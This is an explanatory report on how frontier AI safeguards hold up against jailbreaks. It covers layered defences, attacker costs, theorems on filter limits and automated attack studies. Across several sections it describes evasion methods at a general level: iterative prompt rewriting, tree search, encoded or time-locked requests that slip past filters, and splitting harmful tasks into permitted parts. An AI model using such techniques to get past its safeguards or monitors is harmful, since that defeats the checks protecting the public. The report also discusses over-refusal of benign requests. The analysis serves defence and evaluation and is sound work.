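# How well frontier AI safeguards withstand determined attackers, and how fast criminals adopt generative AI

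## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the people who attack them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions on almost any subject, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The most capable ones, called frontier models, can also help people do serious damage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested such models since 2023, asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. In computer security, frontier models can do more of the work themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document released with the company's flagship model in September 2026, describes a test in which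 Astra looked for flaws in a widely used web browser without human guidance. It found previously unknown ones and had a working attack on the official release after 41 hours.

Safeguards are the technical and organisational measures developers take to stop people from using their models for harm. No single measure works every time, so developers combine several. This approach is usually called defence in depth, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses that term.

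### One request, several layers

A virologist working on a vaccine and a user who wants a biological weapon could both ask a public chatbot why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. Such knowledge is dual-use, which makes the request hard to handle at every layer of safeguards it passes through.

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which people or other AI models rate the model's answers until it reliably declines dangerous requests. The model can use the whole conversation, including hints of intent from many messages earlier, but it cannot check who is typing or what the same person asked from another account. OpenAI tested this safeguard separately, on prompts from real traffic, synthetic data and red teaming (authorised testing in which people or programs play the attacker). Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe answers to severe biology requests and 0.970 for dual-use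 ones, compared with 0.943 and 0.911 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such scores somewhat overstate the strength of the defence, because a real attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), widely known techniques could at that time get around the trained refusals of most models.

The next layer consists of classifiers, separate models that read the user's input, the main model's output or its internal activity, and block or flag exchanges that look harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes them as standard on frontier models, but a second language model that reads every word adds delay and uses more computing power, so developers run lighter checks first. In higher-risk uses of Astra, small classifiers track the model's activations, the numerical signals inside it as it composes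 an answer. If the pattern looks dangerous, the system stops sending text to the user until another check has confirmed or ruled out the danger. Every conversation also goes through a fast classifier that checks only whether the subject is sensitive. If it is, a slower model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policy, sorts the answer by type of threat and blocks the high-risk types. This layer should block the question about the respiratory virus even if Astra would answer it, because OpenAI withholds that kind of laboratory troubleshooting from ordinary users.

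Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has a comparable arrangement. According to SC Media, a trade publication, Anthropic screens the model's activations and then runs a classifier. If a request is flagged, Anthropic passes it to a weaker model and tells the user. In August 2026 Anthropic was still diverting questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology.

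Classifiers don't catch misuse that their designers left out of scope. Anthropic says Fable 5's cyber classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that don't involve malware, for example. Classifiers also make mistakes, both letting harmful requests through and blocking harmless ones. Anthropic allows a request only if it looks clearly safe, and accepts that this "safety margin" will block some harmless work. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5.1, which had stronger cyber skills.

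Added defences can block many harmless requests. In an experiment in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026), a model without them refused 8 of 100 benign prompts. With either a guard model or a probe on the model's activations, 26 went unanswered. An extra instruction that primed the model to refuse raised the number to 39. Two layers also do not necessarily protect twice as well as one. A monitor adds little if the model would have refused most of what it stops, which is the problem named in the title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026). OpenAI trains its refusals and its classifiers separately in the hope that they will fail on different requests.

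A user can break a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several weeks, and each piece may pass. Account monitoring is meant to catch this. Anthropic runs larger classifiers on past traffic, where speed matters less, and since Fable 5 it has kept all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to find attacks that span many requests. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The consequences range from a stricter version of the model, which refuses more dual-use questions, to a ban. Businesses that serve customers through OpenAI's interface can attach an identifier to each customer, which lets OpenAI act against one person without affecting the others.

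This layer often acts after the model has answered, and it depends on linking activity to a person. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. Someone who returns under another name after a ban may start with a clean record.

Some users, such as virologists, need answers that safeguards would block, so developers offer them vetted access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable with its safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI reports that, on tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates that a software flaw is usable), Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a tier for verified defenders.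 Vetting checks the applicant, so it fails when someone steals an approved customer's credentials or wins approval under false pretences. OpenAI limits the damage by keeping other blocks in place. Even under Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

All of these safeguards except refusal training depend on the developer running the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it without the classifiers. AISI notes that removing the trained refusals also takes few resources.

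### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only reaches into the safety margin, narrow if it unlocks one harmful behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. Testers broadly agree that a universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain, but they set different thresholds. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, requires success on more than three quarters of a domain's requests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In a public challenge to break an early version of its classifiers, Anthropic required answers to all eight of the challenge's questions about chemical weapons.

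Someone who claims to have broken a model may mean that it complied once, or that they have a technique that works repeatedly across a domain. Getting accurate and useful answers is a third outcome, and someone causing harm with them is a fourth. People often confuse these outcomes, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the next.

In Anthropic's challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four got past them on all eight. Graders scored answers by counting specific details that an unguarded version of the model regularly supplied. Jailbroken answers averaged 4.2 points on the first question, compared with 6.8 for unguarded ones, and 6.0 on the sixth, compared with 9.6. Participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, which probably explains much of the gap. On the second question, jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than unguarded ones.

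A small trial by Anthropic gives stronger evidence that jailbreaking can reduce a model's performance, a loss researchers call a jailbreak tax. Twenty-four people with a background in science but not biology had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had internet search, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet search group, even with an extra day to make up for technical trouble. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. Anthropic acknowledges that eight people per group and a single jailbreak cannot establish a general rule. The universal jailbreaks AISI found, by contrast, extracted information about as accurate as a similar model with no safeguards would have given.

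A correct answer can also provide no uplift. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already had. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks gives the lowest rating to a technique with no uplift, however thoroughly it defeats the safeguards. Even with uplift, causing harm takes other things, such as materials, practical skill, a target and some luck in not getting caught. AISI warns that a model's compliance in its tests may not indicate risk, since the information may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

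### Who attacks, and what "determined" costs

OpenAI's biological threat models distinguish lone individuals, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous agents. For attacks on a commercial chatbot, sorting attackers by budget and goal is more practical. The figures below are rough, order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Attacker | Skill | Money | Patience | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious user | Copies what others post | A subscription at most | Minutes to an evening | To see whether it works |
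| Petty criminal | Some knowledge of the trade, little of AI | Tens to hundreds of dollars | Hours, then another model | Quick income |
| Organised group | Recruits or buys it | Thousands of dollars or more, if it pays | Weeks to months | Steady income, or an attack for a cause |
| State service | Specialist staff | Seldom the limit | Months to years | Espionage, sabotage, influence |
| Professional tester | High, often with privileged access | A contract or a bounty | Days to weeks | To find the weakness before others do |

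Attackers also differ in how they gain access. Curious users and petty criminals will mostly reuse published techniques. Anthropic considers this the most likely route to a serious weapon too, and in 2025 it expected effective public jailbreaks of its classifiers to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. The other routes it considers demand more of the attacker: discovering a jailbreak and keeping it secret, buying one, abusing a vetted account, stealing the model's weights, or obtaining weights that someone else stole and spread. Anthropic also considers attackers who need none of these and learn enough from questions that look benign.

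The effort an attacker needs depends on the system. The four people who completed Anthropic's challenge each spent an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 hours on average. The company's highest bounty for a universal jailbreak, $26,000, would pay $520 an hour for 50 hours of work. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one system and over seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. FAR.AI ran an automated toolkit against four models and estimated what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak with it. The estimate was $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. The toolkit found none for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These estimates cover the search, not black-market prices. They also assume a low-effort attacker; with real expertise, the number of universal jailbreaks found for some models rose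 about tenfold.

On these figures, a determined attacker of a well-defended model is someone prepared to put in tens of hours of skilled work or spend more than ten thousand dollars, and to continue after blocks and bans. The weakest models take little determination to break. Finding a jailbreak may not be enough, though. Anthropic assumes that a novice building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so the jailbreak would have to keep working that long despite monitoring and repairs. FAR.AI argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several, so for many purposes what matters is how hard it is to jailbreak the weakest model good enough for the job.

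The time testers take to break a safeguard does not directly show how long a criminal would need. OpenAI told its outside testers which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, which ordinary customers are not told, and one part of its own automated testing took an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time. Few criminals could get that information or that much computing power. Criminals also need a technique to keep working, while testers can stop once it has worked.

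### Trying, using and depending

Criminals can adopt generative AI without breaking any safeguard. A fluent business letter in French looks harmless whether an exporter or a swindler asked for it. Evidence that criminals have "adopted" AI therefore does not by itself show that safeguards fail, and "adopted" has at least three meanings.

A swindler who opens an account, asks for a few letters and loses interest has tried the tool. One who drafts every letter with it uses it routinely, but could go back to old templates and would only work more slowly. A gang depends on the tool if it couldn't send letters to French victims without it, because no member writes French and a hired translator would cost too much to leave a profit. The border between routine use and dependence is blurred, because a tool that makes each letter cheaper also makes extra letters worth sending, and those extra letters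 depend on it.

Trying a model, using it routinely and depending on it require different evidence. A single chat log is enough to show that a criminal tried a model. A developer can detect routine use by tracking account activity over weeks or months, as long as the person keeps the same account. Logs can't show whether a gang depends on a model, because they don't record what it would have done without one. Investigators have to infer that from the gang's skills, its earlier operations and what happens when it loses access. Counts of banned accounts are also ambiguous, since they can rise because more criminals are trying the tools, because the developer has become better at catching them, or because the same people keep returning under new names.

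## What theory says about complete protection

Attackers find new ways around safeguards after developers repair them. Since 2023, computer scientists have tried to prove that no amount of repair will produce a complete defence. Their main results concern refusal training, filters that judge each exchange separately, and filters that use much less computing power than the model they protect. Each proof shows that a successful attack exists, but not how hard it is to find, which matters more to most defenders.

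### Rare behaviour and long prompts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Refusal training makes harmful continuations very unlikely, but usually not impossible. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can make harmful continuations likely again.

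They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before the user types anything, the bad source has a small weight, α. The model predicts each sentence from the text before it, so a sentence that the bad source would be more likely to write shifts weight towards that source. The proof assumes that the two sources never become too similar. On average, each sentence from the bad source must multiply the odds in its favour by at least e^β, for some fixed β. The model then behaves almost as badly as the bad source once the prompt reaches this many sentences:

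(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

Here ε is roughly the gap that remains between the model's behaviour and that of the bad source. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, making the bad source much rarer adds little to it. If further training cut α by a factor of a million, the attacker would need another 13.8/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for models in the Llama family, so the attacker would need at most three more sentences. In their test on a chat version of Llama 2, about three sentences were enough to turn an agreeable model disagreeable.

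Some common defences force an attacker to write a longer prompt but don't make the attack impossible. If a safety instruction precedes the conversation, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of the instruction. During a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and pull it back towards good behaviour, so the attacker has to write more. Having the model draft n answers and release only the best-behaved one adds just (log n)/β sentences to the prompt the attacker needs.

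The theorem does not apply to a behaviour that training has removed entirely, and it covers the model alone, without any classifier around it. It guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad, but a usable laboratory protocol needs pages of correct detail. The experiments concerned disagreeable and anti-immigration statements, which take no special knowledge to produce. The proof also builds its prompt from sentences generated by the bad source, and nobody can separate that source from the rest of a real model. Wolf and colleagues could use a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained to misbehave as a stand-in, because Llama 2's weights are public. Someone attacking a closed model would need a stand-in made from a different model, which might not work as well.

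### Harm assembled from permitted parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that no classifier can catch everything the model fails to refuse.

Part of Glukhov and colleagues' argument concerns software. To block malicious programs, a filter must judge what a piece of code will do. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computing, shows that no general procedure can answer such questions correctly for every program. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly holds only for idealised computers with unlimited memory. Virus scanners face the same difficulty and are still useful.

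If a model can encode its answers on request and the user can decode them, a filter that checks only the output cannot distinguish harmless text from encoded forbidden text. For any forbidden text and any harmless text, some code turns the first into the second, so the filter could guarantee that no forbidden text gets through only by blocking every output. This strict result does not hold for a filter that also checks the request, because the request contains the instruction to encode.

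The argument closest to everyday misuse is that an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, such as the separate functions of a piece of ransomware. Even a filter that never makes a mistake will pass every part if it checks each exchange separately. The attacker has to know which parts to request and how they fit together, so this kind of attack helps an expert more than a novice. In the extreme case, a model supplies single letters, and anyone who could arrange them into a forbidden text would already know the text.

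That limit has since weakened. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) used a small language model to do the planning. It split a hazardous question into harmless-looking ones, put them to a larger model and combined the answers. On multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry, this method extracted more forbidden information than an automated jailbreak and triggered the filter less often.

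The same paper replaces the impossibility with a trade-off. It measures leakage by how much the answers raise an attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If a defence keeps the expected leakage of each answer below a limit ε, and the answers are independent, then k answers leak no more than kε. One way to stay below the limit is to withhold answers at random, so that the fraction of questions answered is ε divided by the leakage of the worst possible question.

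Suppose a developer wants the answers to a hundred questions to leak no more in total than the answer to the worst single question could. Each answer may then leak only a hundredth of that amount, and a simple defence achieves this by answering one question in a hundred, even for honest users. Cleverer defences could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence within the limit also restricts what honest users can learn if they want to know much the same things as the attacker. The restriction would therefore affect a virologist far more than a poet, who would lose little.

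The guarantee also depends on k, the number of questions one attacker can ask. A developer that cannot tell when ten accounts belong to the same person does not know k. This strengthens the 2023 paper's advice to treat misuse as a security problem and to use access controls and user monitoring as well as filters.

### Filters that are cheaper than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that a filter that uses much less computing than the model can leave attackers a way past it. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of encrypting a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computing.

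Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 1996. The sender multiplies two large prime numbers to get n and picks a random number r. The key to the message is the remainder left after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n. The sender can take a shortcut because they know the primes. Everyone else has to do all t squarings one after another, so extra computers do not speed this up.

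In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle, which looks like random digits. A language model uses random numbers to pick its words, and the attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle's digits to generate a prompt that reads like an innocent one. The target model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs for far fewer than t steps could tell the prompt from an innocent one only by breaking the puzzle, which cryptographers believe is infeasible in so few steps.

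The result depends on that belief, on the filter having far less computing power than the model, and on the filter having no access to the model's weights. Ball and colleagues prove that there are models no such filter can protect, but the one they construct is unusual because it has a special mode for finding and opening hidden puzzles. They concede that this may look contrived, but argue that an external filter has to work with any model, and that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real attacks before. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical.

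Ordinary models do something similar when they decode a message that a filter cannot read. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a follow-up in which researchers got enciphered requests past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, so the gap existed in real products, at least in 2025. The headline is stronger than the theorem, which does not establish whether any particular pairing of model and filter has such a hole.

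A companion theorem shows that a filter that reads the model's answer can fail, even if it is more powerful than the model, when the harm emerges only after more computing than the filter can do. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) revisits the proof, which constructs a new standard of harm along with the new model. Ball and colleagues themselves note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for a weapon are closer to that easy case than their own example, a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

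The published version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026) concludes that the resources devoted to safety must match or exceed those devoted to capability. Its theorem supports only the narrower claim that a filter cannot protect every possible model if it uses much less computation than the model and has no access to the model's internals. The theorem does not show that a filter as large as the model would be enough. Nor does it cover the classifiers at OpenAI and Anthropic that read a model's activations. These might detect a hidden request once the model has decoded it, though only experiments can show how reliably. Anthropic's larger classifiers, which review stored traffic, could also take the time to solve a puzzle that hides a request, but the attacker would already have the model's response.

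### Later theorems

Work published in 2026 extends these results and explores ways round them. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) combines the two main lines of work by analysing systems in which training leaves every behaviour possible and the surrounding filters have limited computing power, a combination it describes as typical of deployed models.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) deals with defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. A defence that preserves usefulness leaves safe prompts unchanged. If it is also continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the prompt makes only a tiny change in the rewritten version, it must also leave prompts on the border between safe and unsafe unchanged, because there are safe prompts arbitrarily close to them. Under further conditions, a whole region of unsafe prompts gets through. The theorem does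 not cover a classifier that blocks prompts outright, because such a classifier switches abruptly from full access to none. For a finite set of prompts, the paper has a milder result that a complete defence must turn some different prompts into the same one, which is little burden for a system that gives every harmful request the same refusal.

Some theoretical results are positive. Smoothing defences make several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combine the model's responses, because a finely tuned attack often fails when its wording changes. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses all defences of this type theoretically and proposes a method that repairs the altered text so that honest users still get good answers. A guarantee for such a defence is compatible with the impossibility theorems if it covers only a stated class of attacks or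 allows some chance of failure.

### What an attack costs to find

Locks and ciphers are not complete defences either. A burglar with enough time can open any safe, so testers rate safes by how long they resist attack. The American rating TL-30 means 30 minutes of working time against an attack with tools. An attacker can try every key to a cipher, but each extra bit in the key doubles the work. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, ordinary computers would need trillions of years to break RSA, a widely used cipher, while a quantum computer could do it fairly easily. People trust a cipher as long as the best known attack needs too much computing power to be practical, and replace it when someone finds a more efficient attack.

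By this standard, the impossibility theorems establish very little. Wolf and colleagues' formula gives the length of a prompt, but a short prompt can still be hard to find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^47 ways to extend a prompt by ten fragments. No attacker tries these at random, so the effort required depends on how much the attacker learns from each failed attempt.

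*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) derives a lower bound on the number of queries an attack needs. An attacker who will accept an error rate of ε needs at least log(1/ε)/I queries, where I is the number of useful bits each response reveals. An error rate of 1% requires 6.6 bits, which takes at least 14 queries if each response reveals half a bit and more than 1,300 if it reveals 0.005 bits. In experiments on seven models, revealing the model's reasoning or its word probabilities cut the median jailbreak from thousands of queries to tens. Developers can therefore make attacks take more queries by showing users less, though this doesn't provide complete protection. The size of the increase depends on how much a real system leaks, which developers have to measure.

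*Escaping Alignment* (2026) studied attackers who try many random variations of a request. Success did not follow a fixed power law, the simple curve that earlier work had found. After about 10,000 attempts, most requests had succeeded but some had not, and for those the experiment gives only a minimum number of attempts needed. A developer who tests a hundred variations and extends the curve could badly misjudge how many attempts an attacker would need.

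*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures attacks by computing instead of attempts, because some attempts need more computing than others. If a second model rewrites the prompt after each refusal, every step takes an extra two operations per parameter of that model for each word fragment it processes. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a thousand fragments, that is 14 trillion operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in well under a second. A defence that machines can wear down in a few hundred attempts is therefore cheap to break, unlike one that takes skilled people days.

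The theorems allow for safeguards that most attackers lack the resources to break, but they don't show that any developer has built one. Whether a safeguard meets that standard depends on the attackers' resources and the measured difficulty of breaking it, which differs enormously between models. Those measurements are also less dependable than estimates of how hard a cipher is to break. Confidence in RSA rests on a mathematical problem that experts have failed for decades to solve efficiently on ordinary computers, whereas confidence in a safeguard rests on the attacks people have tried so far, often over a few months. Breaking one RSA key also doesn't break others, while other attackers can reuse a published universal jailbreak with almost no effort until the developer fixes the flaw.

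## Automated attacks in controlled experiments

Researchers can test a safeguard cheaply by having software attack it thousands of times. The experiment needs a set of harmful requests, an attacking program with a budget, a target model, and a judge, usually another language model, that classifies answers as harmful or not. The attack success rate is the share of requests or attempts that ended in a harmful answer. Changing the requests, the attacking program, its budget, or the judge can change this rate severalfold, although people often quote it as a property of the target.

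### What moves a success rate

Some test sets contain harmless requests, and a model that answers them gets a bad score without being dangerous. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) re-examined 160 requests that other researchers had written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the requests had succeeded without any jailbreak. One was a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which those policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues considered one of the ten requests about politics a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless.

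Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's ability. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), researchers removed the refusals of 22 language models and tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. Success rose steadily with the attacker's general ability and fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. An experiment that tests a strong model against a weak attacker will therefore make the strong model look safe, and the result can become outdated as soon as better attackers appear.

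More attempts also raise the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% on the same 160 requests, without a jailbreak, by drawing 50 answers to each from an older Llama model. How researchers combine the results can matter as much. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, used four reasoning models to attack nine targets with 70 harmful requests and reported an overall success rate of 97.14%. That is exactly 68 out of 70, so they may have counted a request as broken if any attacker succeeded against any target, and the average success rate for a single attacker and target could have been much lower.

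The judge is the hardest part to get right. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share α of requests, and the judge flags a share t of the harmful answers and a share f of the harmless ones. On average, the measured rate will be:

tα + f(1 − α)

If the true jailbreak rate is 2%, a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will report a rate of 6.7%, and most of the jailbreaks it reports will be mistakes. A judge can also make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both have a true rate of 50%. A judge that is right 80% of the time on each could still score one at 46% and the other at 60%.

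Such errors are common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human ratings of 6,642 answers that four open-weight models gave under attack. One judge had already flagged them all as harmful, but the human raters agreed on only 1,437. Four other judges, all specialised safety models, did little better than chance on a balanced sample of the answers. Judges sometimes made the same mistakes, so using a panel does not necessarily solve the problem. On one model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for the judge's errors.

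This was a hard test for the judges, since it left out the plain refusals that almost any judge would recognise. The judges were also much weaker than current frontier models. But in many experiments a panel does the same job, sorting answers that another program has already flagged.

### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Nicola Franco, who heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) in Turin, has run a large experiment of this kind on three of Anthropic's models, without Anthropic's involvement. The first version of the study appeared on 15 June 2026, according to AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026), and covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The current version, Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), adds Fable 5.1.

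Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from cybercrime and child safety to copyright infringement and medical advice. The attackers were open-weight models that did not refuse requests, and they saw only the target's text responses. They used four families of attack. In tree search, the attacker writes several versions of a request, keeps the most promising and revises them for up to three rounds. In iterative refinement, it rewrites a prompt after each refusal. In one-shot persuasion, it rewords the request persuasively once, without feedback. The last family applies fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role-play templates, without adapting them to the target.

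A scoring model flagged possible successes during the attack. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed the flagged answers, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four judges rated the answer harmful.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| These two combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
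| Iterative refinement (only part of the requests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

These rates are confirmed jailbreaks as a share of attempts. Each model faced one tree search attempt and one persuasion attempt for each of 7,826 requests, or 15,652 attempts in all. A tree search attempt is a whole search with many prompts, so the 8.75% for Fable 5.1 means that the search succeeded on 685 requests, not that a single message has an 8.75% chance of getting a harmful answer. Franco argues that, with millions of interactions a day, rates of this size would produce a steady stream of harmful output. That would be true only if many of those interactions were determined attacks.

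Attacks that adapted to the target worked far more often than fixed disguises, which almost never succeeded in 46,956 attempts each on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. More than half of tree search's successes against each Fable model came in the first round. Further rounds added little, though Franco allowed only three in total.

The choice of judges changed the results considerably. In Franco's first version, an answer needed two votes out of three, and one of the judges confirmed almost everything it reviewed. Tree search scored 11.51% against Opus 4.8 and 6.10% against Fable 5. With the new panel, those rates fell to 8.52% and 5.02%. This panel also has an outlier, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which confirmed only 20% of the flagged answers, while the other judges confirmed 58% to 67%. An answer therefore usually needed the votes of all four other judges. The next table gives the combined rates for tree search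 and persuasion under different rules.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 does best under every voting rule. Fable 5.1 does worse than Opus 4.8 only if the rule requires more than two votes. Humans have not checked the verdicts on a large scale, but Franco read a small sample and found that about a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with a refusal or a warning, then supplied the substance anyway. The panel was right to count these answers, which a judge that read only the first lines would have missed.

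The apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may instead reflect a change of attacker. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker model and did not rerun Fable 5 against it. He argues that a better attacker would raise success in both attack families by similar amounts, whereas success rose about 18-fold for persuasion but only 1.7-fold for tree search, and fell by almost half for tree search on child-safety requests. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because one-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes its only prompt, so a better writer might help most there. Franco treats the direction of the change as better supported than its size.

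Fable 5 also left many attempts unanswered, returning some text in 56.1% of the combined attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded at similar rates: 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The gap remained for persuasion, which succeeded in 0.7% of answered attempts for Fable 5, 3.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search came largely from declining to engage. An attacker who gets no answer has still failed, so this helps explain the advantage without reducing it. Honest users would be worse off if the model left their requests unanswered as often, but the experiment did not measure this.

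The rates differ widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. Opus 4.8 did badly on technical crime, with rates of 26.7% for phishing and ransomware and 21.9% for developing exploits, while both Fable models stayed at or near zero. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and white-collar crime, at 31.7%. Fable 5 had the worst rate of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. Roughly a fifth of the requests fall in the category that includes medical, legal and financial advice. A developer worried about cyberattacks would learn more from the cybersecurity rates than from the overall ranking. Those rates were 9.24% for Opus 4.8, 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1.

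Franco concludes that even the most tested frontier models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". The evidence supports this for an attacker who would accept any of thousands of harmful answers, but the typical attack failed more than nine times in ten when the attacker needed a particular answer. Franco did not look for universal jailbreaks, so the results are compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find one for Fable 5 with its automated toolkit. The experiment also did not reproduce a full product's filters and account monitoring, which would stop some of these attacks.

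### The same attack in a different context

Businesses that build on a language model usually give it a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and tells the model, for example, to act as a maths teacher. Most experiments leave it out. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August 2026), Park, Kim and colleagues tested whether this omission matters. They prepared jailbreaks against seven open-weight models in their default state, then sent the same jailbreaks to the same models with a system prompt that gave them a personality. The five personalities came from a standard psychological framework and had nothing to do with safety.

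One attack succeeded on 2% of requests against a small Llama 2 model by default, and on 58% when the system prompt gave the model a conscientious personality. Changing the personality of a Llama 3.1 model reduced another attack's success rate from 54% to 2%. Without a jailbreak, no harmful request succeeded under any personality, so ordinary testing would not have revealed these differences.

No personality was safe or dangerous in general. The conscientious one added 56 percentage points under one attack, four under a second and none under a third, all on the same model. Park and colleagues also tested 15 everyday roles, using prompts from a popular public collection, in a setting where the default rate was 14%. A philosophy tutor role raised the rate by 50 points, and a performance engineer role lowered it by ten. Rewording a prompt could also change the rate. On one model, the original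 description of an agreeable personality gave a rate of 6%, while ten paraphrases averaged 18%.

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality gave a higher success rate than the default, but the increases varied widely in size. Each rate is based on 50 requests, so some increases, such as one from 96% to 98%, were a single request. The large shifts are more convincing. Park and colleagues also found that they could predict success from the model's internal activity just before it answered. Across the six states of one model, the activity's average position along a direction associated with refusal correlated closely with the success rate (r = 0.94), though this does not establish that the position causes the refusals.

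The increases probably deserve more weight than the decreases, because an attacker could adjust a jailbreak that a system prompt happened to block. Park and colleagues did not adjust theirs. All seven models are small and old by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether frontier models vary as much. Until someone tests that, a rate that a developer measures without a system prompt is weak evidence about a product that uses one.

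### Defences against attackers who adapt

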